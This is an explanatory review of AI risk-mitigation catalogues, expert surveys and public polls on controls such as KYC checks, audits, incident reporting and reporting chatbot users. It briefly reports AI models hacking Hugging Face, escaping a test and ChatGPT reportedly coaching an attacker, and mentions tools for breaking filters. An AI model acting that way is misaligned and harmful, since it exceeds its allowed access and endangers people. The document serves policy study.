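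A public body may also publish a draft and invite anyone to comment, as the US standards agency NIST did with its guidance on the misuse of AI models. This can bring in people the compilers wouldn't have thought to ask, though mostly those with the time and expertise to write a detailed response.

### The MIT scan of 831 measures

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count of proposed controls. It lists 831 measures, defined as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, drawn from 13 documents from 2023 to 2025. The documents include government guidance, academic papers, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a Californian bill and a survey of 76 experts.

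The researchers had hoped that AI models could do much of the extraction, but the models sometimes missed measures, merged several into one or made some up. People therefore checked the entries against the documents. To sort the measures, the researchers grouped those from four documents, tested the groups on further documents and revised them, repeating this three times. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories.

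| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |

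The other 16 measures, about 2%, fitted nowhere. They included "avoiding hype" and a safety-first culture.

The 12% doesn't measure the share of model-level safeguards. Almost a third of the technical measures protect models and computers from theft and tampering, which doesn't change what a model will say. Removing harmful material from training data does change the model, but the researchers put it under data governance, an operational process.

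The non-technical controls on users and providers fall into several subcategories:

| Subcategory | Examples | Measures | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access management | KYC checks, acceptable use policies | 23 | 7 |
| Staged deployment | Opening access to a few users first | 8 | 5 |
| Monitoring after release | Automated misuse detection, analysis of usage patterns | 50 | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | Response plans, emergency shutdown | 30 | 9 |
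| Incident reporting | Breach notification, records of near misses | 30 | 11 |
| Testing and auditing | Outside audits, attacks by hired testers | 127 | 12 |
| Risk disclosure | Telling a government about a large training run | 44 | 11 |

Even these subcategories are mixed. Access management includes limits on retraining a model, and monitoring after release covers new abilities in the model as well as misuse by its users.

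No newer count has replaced this one. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a first version that the MIT AI Risk Initiative released for public feedback in July, had the same totals as the December paper. In August 2026 the group still called its classification preliminary. It has said it is working on a systematic review, which would search the literature more thoroughly.

### Why the counts don't measure importance

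Some documents divide their advice much more finely than others. NIST's profile for generative AI supplied 203 of the measures and a British government paper 170, together 45% of the total, while the Californian bill supplied only 10. An instruction to vet users would count as one measure, while instructions to confirm the user's name, contact the employer, ask about the intended use and repeat the checks every year would count as four, although they describe much the same control.

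The same measure can also count more than once. The figures for the 13 documents add up to exactly 831, so the researchers can't have merged measures that appeared in several of them. The MIT group's separate catalogue of risks, which passed 1,700 entries in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025), also lists equivalent concepts from different sources as separate entries, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026).

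The counts also depend on where the boundaries between categories fall. "Risk management" covers everything from checking a supplier before buying an AI system to assessing a developer's whole safety framework. If the researchers had split it into four subcategories, it would no longer stand out. Access management is a narrower category, which is one reason its count looks small.

The low share of technical measures may reflect the kind of documents chosen more than what reduces risk. Saeri and colleagues started from documents they already knew, followed references and looked for work by prominent authors. They included only documents in English, most of them from the US, the EU or Britain. They also looked for structured lists of measures, which governments and policy researchers tend to write, so a paper on a new method of refusal training would not have qualified.

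Counting documents instead of measures avoids some of these problems, because each document counts only once. By this count, incident reporting is a more common recommendation than access management, which six of the 13 documents leave out. But companies don't always follow common recommendations. In late 2025, for example, leading developers had no published incident-reporting frameworks.

The scan didn't assess how well any measure works or what it costs. Only nine measures, found in five documents, involve training models to follow human values and intentions, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative singled out this training in July 2025 as fundamentally important for preventing catastrophes.

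Effectiveness also depends on the risk, so a list is more useful if it shows which risk each measure addresses. Seven of the 13 documents do this explicitly, two do it indirectly, and four don't do it.

### The same controls in two catalogues

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue for people drafting standards and codes of practice, particularly under the EU's AI Act. They put the text in the public domain so drafters could paste it into their own documents. They describe each measure but leave regulators and standards bodies to decide when a company should use it. They label a measure "experimental" if researchers still know little about its drawbacks.

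Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers and list methods in tables, with a sentence or two on how companies use each one. They don't recommend policies, and they warn that not every method suits every developer.

| Control | Catalogue for standards (2024) | International AI Safety Report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| KYC check | An example in the description of another method | Part of an entry on access control and user vetting |
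| Suspending users | Part of "structured access", under cybersecurity | Part of the same entry on access control |
| Usage monitoring | Part of "structured access"; separate entries concern new abilities and unexpected uses | A technical safeguard, "user interaction monitors" |
| Rules on use | Entries on limiting a model's uses and on terms for open models | A separate entry, "acceptable use policies" |
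| Incident notification | Companies that deploy a model report problems to its developer and regulators | A governance practice, "incident reporting" |

The difference is clearest for KYC checks. The 2024 catalogue includes them under bow-tie analysis, which diagrams a risk with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In the catalogue's example, an AI model explains how to make a biological weapon, and KYC policies appear on the right, among the controls that limit the damage afterwards. This placement is odd because a provider normally checks a customer before the customer can use the model. The catalogue's deployment and cybersecurity measures have no entry on customer checks. In the 2026 report, KYC screening is part of a named practice that companies already use.

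Timing may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI launched its check on organisations in April 2025, between the two publications. Gipiškis and colleagues also mostly left out measures that ISO standards already covered, so a missing entry doesn't mean that they considered a control unimportant.

The 2024 catalogue covers the limits of vetting for open-weight models in more detail than the 2026 report. A developer can require people to accept terms of use before they download the files, and needs to vet each person only once, but the terms often do little to stop unauthorised use or sharing. On hosted services, the 2026 report gives more detail about the side effects of monitoring. Cutting off suspicious users can obstruct safety researchers, who may send the same requests as attackers.

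### Arguments over NIST's draft

In 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute asked for comments on draft guidance for developers of powerful models. The draft covered deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to create sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. It explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (when a model makes up facts). It included a table of example safeguards.

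CDT, a civil liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, objected to these exclusions. They argued that people can misuse a model in order to discriminate, and that leaving this out would encourage developers to care less about it. They also argued that the risks can't be separated. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women, and automated filters often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people, so a safeguard designed without attention to bias could fail the people it is meant to protect.

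The second argument is stronger. NIST covers bias and made-up facts in a separate profile for generative AI, so leaving them out of one list doesn't necessarily mean ignoring them. But a developer who treats bias as a matter for another document may never test whether a misuse filter works equally well for everyone.

The two organisations also wanted developers to consult social scientists, public health experts and people likely to be targets of misuse. They asked NIST to expand its table of safeguards to include guidance and tools for companies that build products on a model. These companies can weaken the model's safeguards by accident, because even retraining on harmless data can erode them.

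Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, wrote from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford. They accepted the focus on misuse but wanted more controls on providers:

- a safety framework, in which the developer sets out in advance how it will keep risks acceptable;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release in a particular setting;
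- incident reports that include near misses and distinguish safety failures from security breaches;
- direct reports to the government, for information that would be dangerous to publish.

They also suggested adding data auditing (checking training data for harmful material) to the table of safeguards. On monitoring, they noted that an AI agent's outputs may look harmless even when its actions are not, so developers should also track how agents affect their surroundings.

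Every addition makes the guidance harder to follow, especially for small developers. Schuett and colleagues estimated that at least 180 published models already met the draft's criteria on size and training method, but thought few, if any, posed serious risks. So they wanted to reserve the most demanding practices for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and let other developers use simpler versions. They also proposed a more extensive risk assessment for open-weight models before release.

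They also asked NIST to mark some practices as more urgent than others, since few developers can adopt everything at once. To do that, NIST would need evidence, or at least expert estimates, of how much each practice reduces risk.

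## Which controls experts rate highest

The MIT scan by Saeri and colleagues counted measures without assessing them, but other researchers have asked experts which ones they would choose. Two of these surveys, from 2023 and 2024, covered KYC checks. Both were done before OpenAI and Anthropic started asking customers for identity documents, so the answers reflect experts' expectations, not observed results.

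### The 2024 survey of 76 experts

One of the 13 documents in the MIT scan was a survey. Its researchers invited 303 experts in 2024, and 76 took part. The experts rated 27 measures from a literature review against four risks: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They judged whether each measure would reduce the risk and whether it was technically feasible, then chose their preferred combination of measures.

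| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 70–91% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Three measures stood out: outside audits, risk assessments before release, and incident reporting, which the survey combined with sharing security information. For every risk, more than 60% of the experts agreed that these three would work, and more than 40% put each of them in their preferred combination.

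Opinion on filters varied most from one risk to another, probably because a filter checks one exchange at a time. A single exchange can show that someone is asking how to make a nerve agent, but it reveals very little about whether a recruitment tool slightly favours men across thousands of applications.

Only 9% of experts called KYC checks infeasible, the largest share for any measure, followed by 8% for unlearning. If all 76 experts answered, that is about seven people against six, so the order means little. Their relatively low effectiveness scores are a more serious problem for both measures.

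KYC checks may have rated lower because of which risks were chosen. They can help against someone seeking a weapon, but not against a biased recruitment tool whose users are all honest employers. Incident reporting has some use against all four risks, because a company can report any kind of incident. A poor rating across a list that includes discrimination is not a good reason for a provider worried mainly about biological weapons to drop KYC checks.

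The percentages also show how many experts thought a measure would work, not how much they thought it would reduce risk. Suppose 100 experts all expect one measure to reduce a risk by 5%, while 60 of them expect another to halve it and 40 expect that one to do nothing. The first measure gets 100% agreement and the second 60%, but the average expected reduction is 5% for the first and 30% for the second. Incident reporting could plausibly resemble the first measure, since laws on reporting data breaches reduced identity theft complaints only modestly.

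### What the experts had to assume

The researchers told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent people oversaw it. This was a reasonable way to get comparable answers, because otherwise one expert might have rated audits lower out of a low opinion of regulators, while another imagined an ideal regulator.

But assuming good laws and competent oversight helps some controls more than others. Incident reporting fails mainly when companies keep quiet or the law defines incidents too narrowly, as California's did when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Audits fail when auditors want to please their clients, as in Gujarat, where auditors passed polluting factories. The assumption removes most of these problems, but skilled users could still get around a filter, which is its main weakness. So reporting and audits may rate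 higher than filters partly because of how the question was worded.

The assumption should have helped KYC checks too, since it rules out careless ones like those of the company registration firms that asked for no identity documents. KYC checks still scored relatively low, perhaps because even careful ones can't reveal a customer's intentions or cover users of open-weight models.

Other experts questioned in the same year doubted that governments would manage the kind of oversight the survey assumed. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. This variant was meant to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. It took place in mid-2024 with 29 European experts, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

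In the first round, 81% of the experts thought it likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. In the second round, the experts rated six factors that might keep the EU's AI rules effective as the technology changes. They rated having enough resources for enforcement highest, with 67% calling it very important. They rated regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, lowest.

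Eighty percent of the panel also opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One expert said developers had promised to give Britain early access to their models for testing and then hadn't done so. These percentages come from rounds of about 20 people, no more than two of whom worked in industry.

### Would company staff have answered differently?

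The 2024 survey also had few respondents from industry. This is a gap, because people who work at AI companies know what a check costs and how often a filter fails. But they also have an interest in light regulation, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily have made the results more accurate.

An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of which ratings might have changed. Of the 92 experts invited in April and May 2023, 51 responded, including 25 staff at leading AI developers. Respondents rated 50 statements about what such developers should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

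| Practice | Agreed | Average, all | Average, company staff | Average, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 98% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Monitoring systems and their uses | 98% | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| Training and other techniques to align models | 96% | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.73 |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| KYC checks | 87% | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
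| Registering large training runs with the state | 78% | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying the state before release | 73% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

(The average for all includes a few people who belong to neither group, so it can fall outside the other two.)

Company staff and other respondents gave almost the same ratings to audits, incident reporting and KYC checks, so more industry respondents in 2024 might have made little difference to those three. Staff were less keen on controls that involve the state, namely registering training runs and notifying a government before release. With so few respondents, though, the difference on any single statement wasn't statistically significant. Across all 50 statements, staff still gave a higher average rating (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from think tanks and non-profits (1.36).

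Of the 38 people who rated know-your-customer (KYC) checks, 33 agreed that developers should carry them out, four were neutral and one didn't know. Nobody disagreed, which was true of only seven of the 50 practices. KYC checks still ranked 30th by average score because only 17 people agreed strongly.

Safety restrictions on the use of models did much better, with 42 of 51 people strongly agreeing. KYC checks are one of the main ways to enforce such restrictions, so some experts seem to have liked the aim more than the checks. It is also easier to agree with a general statement than with a particular procedure, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. They didn't ask for reasons, so weaker agreement could reflect concerns about privacy, cost or people using borrowed passports to pass the checks.

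The results of the two surveys on KYC checks are easy to reconcile, because someone can support a check as a sensible precaution and still expect little from it. Respondents were asked in 2023 whether developers should do the checks, and in 2024 whether the checks would work.

Neither survey places non-technical controls as a group above or below safeguards in the model. In the 2023 survey, alignment techniques scored about the same as usage monitoring and far above KYC checks. In the 2024 survey, audits and reporting scored higher than filters, but unlearning, a safeguard in the model, and KYC checks, a non-technical control, were both near the bottom.

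The experts were more divided about open-weight models, where most of these controls can't be used. In 2023, 84% agreed that developers shouldn't open-source unsafe models, but 14% disagreed, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey.

### Outside verification and telling the authorities

A larger survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered thresholds, meaning the points at which a developer should have to do more. A threshold might be a dangerous ability, an estimated level of risk or an amount of computation used in training. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part.

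Out of 98 statements, the experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average of 1.56 on the same scale from −2 to 2. They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). The support for outside verification fits the high ratings for outside audits in the other surveys. But whether auditors without accreditation should be allowed to verify thresholds was among the five most divisive statements.

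Most of the experts thought that a company should disclose that a model has crossed a threshold and tell the main parties concerned, but they didn't agree on what else it should do. There is no ranking here of refusal training, vetted access and monitoring.

Private-sector respondents were again less enthusiastic about involving public bodies. They averaged 0.5 on whether a developer should notify an independent public body if a model crosses a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33. They leaned slightly against using training computation to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). The 2023 survey found a similar difference, so this one is less likely to be an accident of who replied. However, only about a fifth of respondents came from the private sector, and that group includes more than AI developers.

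Some doubts about using computation as a threshold weren't commercial. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, 25 of 45 participants called computation an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 pointed out that a threshold based on it can quickly go out of date. But 26 said such a threshold should complement other kinds, and only four strongly opposed using it at all.

The consultation also let participants describe in their own words what should happen to a system that crosses a threshold. The most common answer was continuous monitoring with testing, which 15 participants mentioned, followed by accountability and liability (13) and detailed measures to reduce the risk (10). Five wanted compulsory outside evaluation through licences or certificates. Participants had no list to rate, so a low number may only mean that few of them thought of the idea.

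### Ratings since identity checks came into use

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest expert survey from late 2025, a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts that ran from September to November. The experts rated 24 risks and judged who was responsible for dealing with them. They were not asked to judge identity checks on organisations, though OpenAI was already carrying these out by late 2025.

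The experts rated developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible for nearly every risk. They rated users well below both groups, usually as moderately responsible at most. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". Another argued that governments bear even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately the government's job.

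This is a reason to put duties on providers, but not to favour safeguards in the model over identity checks, since the same company would have to run both. Saeri and colleagues do give a reason to act on the model. One model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a single safeguard in it may reduce several risks. Action by end users, they argue, would come too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harm. They also point out that safeguards in the model can't fix problems caused by the structure of the market, such as the concentration of power in a few companies.

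Competition is their main reason for wanting controls on providers as well. A developer that restricts a dangerous capability bears all the lost business, while the benefit goes to society as a whole. Regulation, liability and compulsory insurance would shift some of the cost of harm back to the developer.

The panel gave cloud companies and other suppliers of computing power and data comparatively little responsibility. But the researchers combined in one rating whether someone ought to act, whether they are able to, and whether they contribute to the harm. A cloud company may be hardly to blame for a dangerous model and still be well placed to cut off the computers training it, so the low rating doesn't necessarily count against Egan and Heim's proposal that cloud companies should check their customers.

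The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21% if companies and governments did nothing new, and at 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Both figures may be too high, because specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. Each expert also had to imagine what the efforts would be. One may have pictured better filters and another compulsory audits, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed to any particular control.

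*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is a smaller study of one control. It draws on consultations with 42 AI risk and safety professionals between January and April 2026, and on a questionnaire with 44 respondents, most of whom had also taken part in the consultations. The researchers wanted to define clear types of incident and estimate how often each occurs, how serious it is and whether it is becoming more common. They asked the professionals how they keep informed about AI harms and whether they needed and could use such estimates. The study addresses how to make incident data useful, which the earlier surveys didn't examine when they asked about incident reporting. It doesn't compare monitoring incidents with checking customers or filtering answers.

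Some of the 2024 ratings would probably differ today. KYC checks would be harder to call infeasible now that OpenAI and Anthropic verify some customers' identities. Filters are much better, but so are the automated tools for breaking them, so the rating for filters could rise or fall. Saeri and colleagues suggest a Delphi study in which experts would rate measures against AI risks for effectiveness and practicality. In such a study, experts could also drop the assumption of competent oversight and estimate how much each control would achieve with existing regulators and companies.

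## What the public wants and where it differs from experts

Nobody seems to have given the public and experts the same list of controls and asked both groups which ones belong in a risk catalogue. The closest study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), asked experts and US voters in October 2023 how likely each of 18 AI risks was and how much harm it would do. It also asked who should manage such risks: technology companies, national governments, or international bodies and NGOs. Any of these could require identity checks, so the answers don't show what either group thinks of identity checks. The same survey design would work with a list of controls.

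Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares US adults with AI experts, using surveys from summer and autumn 2024. The public was much more worried, with 51% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 15% of the experts. The groups were closer on regulation. Both worried more that the government would do too little than too much. Most of the public (62%) and most of the experts (53%) had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI well, and similar majorities (59% and 55%) doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. If the groups disagree about particular controls, it is probably not because experts trust the companies much more.

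### What people say about each control

The evidence on individual controls comes from separate polls. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 194* (2026) asked US adults about age checks on social media, and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked them about duties on AI companies. In Canada, Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) included a question on reporting chatbot users to the authorities. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) asked how to protect young people who use chatbots. All four pollsters aimed for nationally representative samples.

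| Measure in the question | Sample and date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Social media companies requiring people to verify their age | 9,750 US adults, May–June 2026 | 78% |
| Age verification to protect young chatbot users | 1,454 Canadians, November–December 2025 | 74–80% (a range covering several safeguards) |
| Independent oversight of chatbots, also to protect the young | Same poll | 60% |
| A legal duty to report chatbot users to the authorities | 4,005 Canadian adults, March 2026 | 32% even if the activity is only "potentially" illegal; another 45% only if it is illegal |
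| Independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | 89% |
| Public disclosure of safety test results for those systems | Same poll | 89% |
| Federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk | Same poll | 80% |

No representative poll seems to have asked about identity checks on adults who use AI services. Pollsters have instead asked about age restrictions, usually for children. In a Leger poll of Canadians, 69% supported age restrictions on chatbots such as ChatGPT and 70% supported them for social media, according to Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*. In a February 2026 poll of over 2,000 US voters by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 82% would bar under-16s from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships.

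People can support an age limit but oppose the checks used to enforce it. El Shennawy reports that when the Canadian publication The Logic asked its subscribers about banning younger children from social media, some supported the ban but opposed enforcing it with age-verification technology.

### When people have to show their own documents

Support for age checks drops when people consider handing over their own identity documents. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2025 British poll in which large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media, and only 19% to use a dating app. In a 2023 US survey, two-thirds were uncomfortable with uploading a government ID to a social media company, and 70% were unwilling to upload their child's.

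Pew found 71% support for age checks on social media in the same year. If both surveys reflected the same population, more than a third of Americans must have supported the checks but disliked the idea of uploading an ID. These views can be consistent, because there are other ways to prove age. In a 2024 Australian study, about two-thirds of adults were comfortable with showing an official ID card, 38% with sharing a face scan or voice print, and 16% with technology that guessed their age by tracking their online activity. They were most comfortable with a token that proves someone is an adult without revealing anything else.

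These preferences are awkward for OpenAI because ChatGPT predicts age partly from how people use their accounts. This means most adults don't have to show a document, but the method resembles the one Australians liked least. The comparison is imperfect, since respondents may have imagined a company tracking them across the internet rather than one looking at its own records.

People also care about who receives the data. Fewer than 5% of Australian adults fully trusted online platforms to store their information securely, and almost half did not trust them at all. In an earlier survey, Australians considered the government best placed to process age-verification data. Users might therefore cooperate more with an AI company's age checks if a public body confirmed their age and passed only the result to the company.

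For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. One participant supported age restrictions but opposed OpenAI's use of the verification company Persona, calling names and birth dates on accounts "unnecessary and violative of privacy". Another, who worked with teenagers, expected them to get around any check. Some technically skilled participants with privacy concerns ran models on their own computers, where no provider can verify or monitor them. Interviews with 20 people recruited on Reddit can't show how common these views are, but they help explain why someone might support a rule and still avoid complying with it.

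How people would behave is less certain. *Americans want kids shielded from the internet* (Gioino, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults by All About Cookies, a commercial site about digital safety. More than half of those who had been asked to verify their age online said they had found a workaround, most often a less regulated website. But some people who tell a pollster they would refuse to verify their age may well comply when they want to use a particular service.

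### Reporting users and reading their conversations

The Canadian poll on reporting users took place a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and asked about "situations like this", in which someone uses a chatbot to discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". Only 9% opposed any legal duty to report, but the rest disagreed about how far it should go. Among women aged 55 and over, 46% wanted companies to report even potentially illegal activity, compared with 17% of men under 35.

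The wording makes it hard to interpret the largest group, the 45% who would limit the duty to illegal activity. Some may have been thinking about whether the conversation was illegal, and others about whether the act it described was. They may have wanted OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but describing violence to a chatbot is usually legal, so the rule they chose might not have covered her.

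In The Logic's survey, published in April, 77% wanted companies to have a duty to report, 10% didn't and 13% were unsure. The respondents were subscribers to a business publication, so the result doesn't represent Canadians in general. El Shennawy describes the duty as covering "suspected imminent violence", but the question printed with the results leaves out "imminent". The difference matters because OpenAI saw no imminent plan in 2025 and so didn't refer the attacker to the police.

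Both surveys predate the September 2026 media reports that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, and support for a duty to report may have grown since then. After those reports, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

People asked about "a user" may think of someone dangerous. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 300 American ChatGPT users about their own conversations, which 82% considered sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which a company, hospital, government agency or other organisation received their chats, and rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, purpose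 and safeguards.

The average rating was 37.6. Asking for consent in advance raised it by about four points compared with not telling people at all, removing identifying details raised it by two, and anonymising the conversations raised it by a little over one. All three together raised it by about 7.5 points, which still left it well below neutral. The rating did not differ significantly by recipient (a government agency or a hospital) or by purpose (fighting terrorism or improving the service).

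This suggests that a good cause isn't enough to make monitoring acceptable. The safeguards that helped are hard to combine with a police referral, which has to identify the user and normally happens without asking them. But none of the scenarios involved a specific threat to someone's life, which might have changed people's minds. The sample also had a higher share of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population.

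Americans seem more willing to accept surveillance of particular suspects than mass surveillance. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults, conducted in February 2026. In the poll, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30% considered it necessary for safety. However, 46% would let the government use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court's warrant. An AI provider's monitoring is hard to classify as mass or targeted, because its software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that deserve a closer look.

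### What people want from the companies

In the Canadian survey on young chatbot users, 56% held AI companies primarily responsible when a young person comes to harm. Far fewer chose parents (12%), the young people themselves (9%) or the government (8%). The experts in the 2025 Delphi study also put much more responsibility on developers than on users, but they put a great deal on governments too.

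Many Americans don't want AI companies to write their own rules. In the Verasight poll, 43% said the industry's proposed regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% were unsure.

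Although the public prefers government to regulate AI, many people doubt that it can do so well. In 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, according to another Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026). Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) found that three-quarters of Canadians doubted any government could keep up with the technology. Most of the European experts in a 2024 study had the same worry. This may be one reason why independent review is popular. When Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first, though only 22% chose it.

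Some popular duties on companies conflict. In a poll for the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin*, 90% said the law should oblige AI companies to serve the best interests of their users, much as it does with doctors and lawyers. Doctors and lawyers also keep secrets, and a company that had to report a user to the police might be acting against that user's interests to protect someone else. The question didn't cover whether the user's interests or the protection of others should come first.

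Elected officials also have mixed priorities. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular policy, with 80% support, and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But stricter privacy rules would restrict the kind of data that a provider might keep for safety reasons, such as passport images and months of conversations.

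### How much of the difference is real

Much of the apparent difference between the public and experts on identity checks comes from the questions they were asked. The public seems to favour the checks, while experts rank them low and prefer duties on providers. But pollsters asked the public whether they supported a check, while the experts who gave know-your-customer (KYC) checks a low score in 2024 were judging whether the checks would work. When researchers asked experts in 2023 whether developers should do KYC checks, 87% agreed, more than the 78% of Americans who support age checks on social media.

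The public has doubts about effectiveness too. In the survey that Gioino reports, 74% supported age-verification laws for social media, but 85% said the current laws were too easy to get around. Only one in five chose age-verification laws as the best way to keep children safe online, while 55% chose parental controls and monitoring tools. So it seems that both groups can support a check without expecting much from it.

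Similar poll questions can produce quite different results. The Angus Reid Institute found that 72% of Americans supported a full ban on social media for under-16s, and 6% were unsure. About two months later, Pew asked Americans a nearly identical question and found 56% support, with 23% unsure. Opposition was almost the same in both polls, at 22% and 21%. Since two polls of the same country can differ by 16 points, a gap of that size between a poll of the public and a survey of experts is weak evidence that the two groups disagree.

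Verasight's 89% may be high for a related reason. Its published figures for support and opposition add up to 100%, which suggests that people couldn't answer "not sure". In the same poll, 56% said they didn't know enough to judge whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more on a model's safety. Some of them would probably have answered "not sure" to the question about independent review too, if they could.

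The subject matters at least as much as the wording. An age check that kept out 80% of the children who tried to use an unsuitable chatbot would protect a lot of children. An identity check that stopped 80% of people who wanted help with a biological weapon would be much less reassuring, because a single person who got through could cause a catastrophe. Someone could reasonably support the first check and rate the second poorly.

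People's preferences about regulation also depend on what the AI is for. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in seven countries modestly preferred international rules to national ones for AI in workplaces and policing, and preferred them more strongly for military AI. People might therefore respond differently to a poll about checks on people seeking help with a weapon than to one about teenagers on social media.

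The choice of respondents probably explains less, although nobody can measure its effect without asking everyone the same questions. The seven-country study found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, which suggests that public support for regulation doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. Experts also disagree among themselves. In Pew's comparison, 60% of AI experts at universities lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A survey that recruited mostly company staff could therefore make experts look further from the public than one that recruited academics.

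The public and experts broadly agree on outside scrutiny. Independent review is at least as popular with Americans as age checks, and experts rate outside audits near the top. In Canada, age verification had more support than independent oversight, but that survey asked only about protecting young people, which age checks target more directly than an oversight body does.

The high scores for "reporting" among both experts and the public aren't evidence of a consensus, because the two groups were asked about different things. Experts gave high ratings to incident reporting, while the Canadian pollsters asked about reporting users. Someone could want OpenAI to tell a regulator that its models had escaped a test and still object to the company sending private conversations to the police. None of the surveys described here asked experts to rate police referrals.

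### Who should decide what a catalogue includes

One argument for leaving the choice to experts is that whether a control works is a factual question. An identity check won't stop a criminal who has borrowed a passport, however many people support the check. Most people also haven't had reason to study the options. Even among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 52% didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. If a catalogue included every popular control, companies might spend money on measures that reassure people without protecting them.

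Lueks and colleagues warn that people may trust a system that only appears trustworthy, so high public acceptance of an age check isn't evidence that it handles their data safely.

One reason to involve the public is that controls have drawbacks as well as benefits. Experts may be able to estimate how many criminals a passport check would stop, but they have no special authority on how much privacy that is worth. The people who would have to show their passports have a better claim to decide. They also have the most to lose if companies do too little. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts consider users and members of the public the most vulnerable to AI risks.

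Public acceptance also matters in practice because users who dislike a control can switch to another service. An expert panel that ignores acceptance may therefore overestimate how well the control works.

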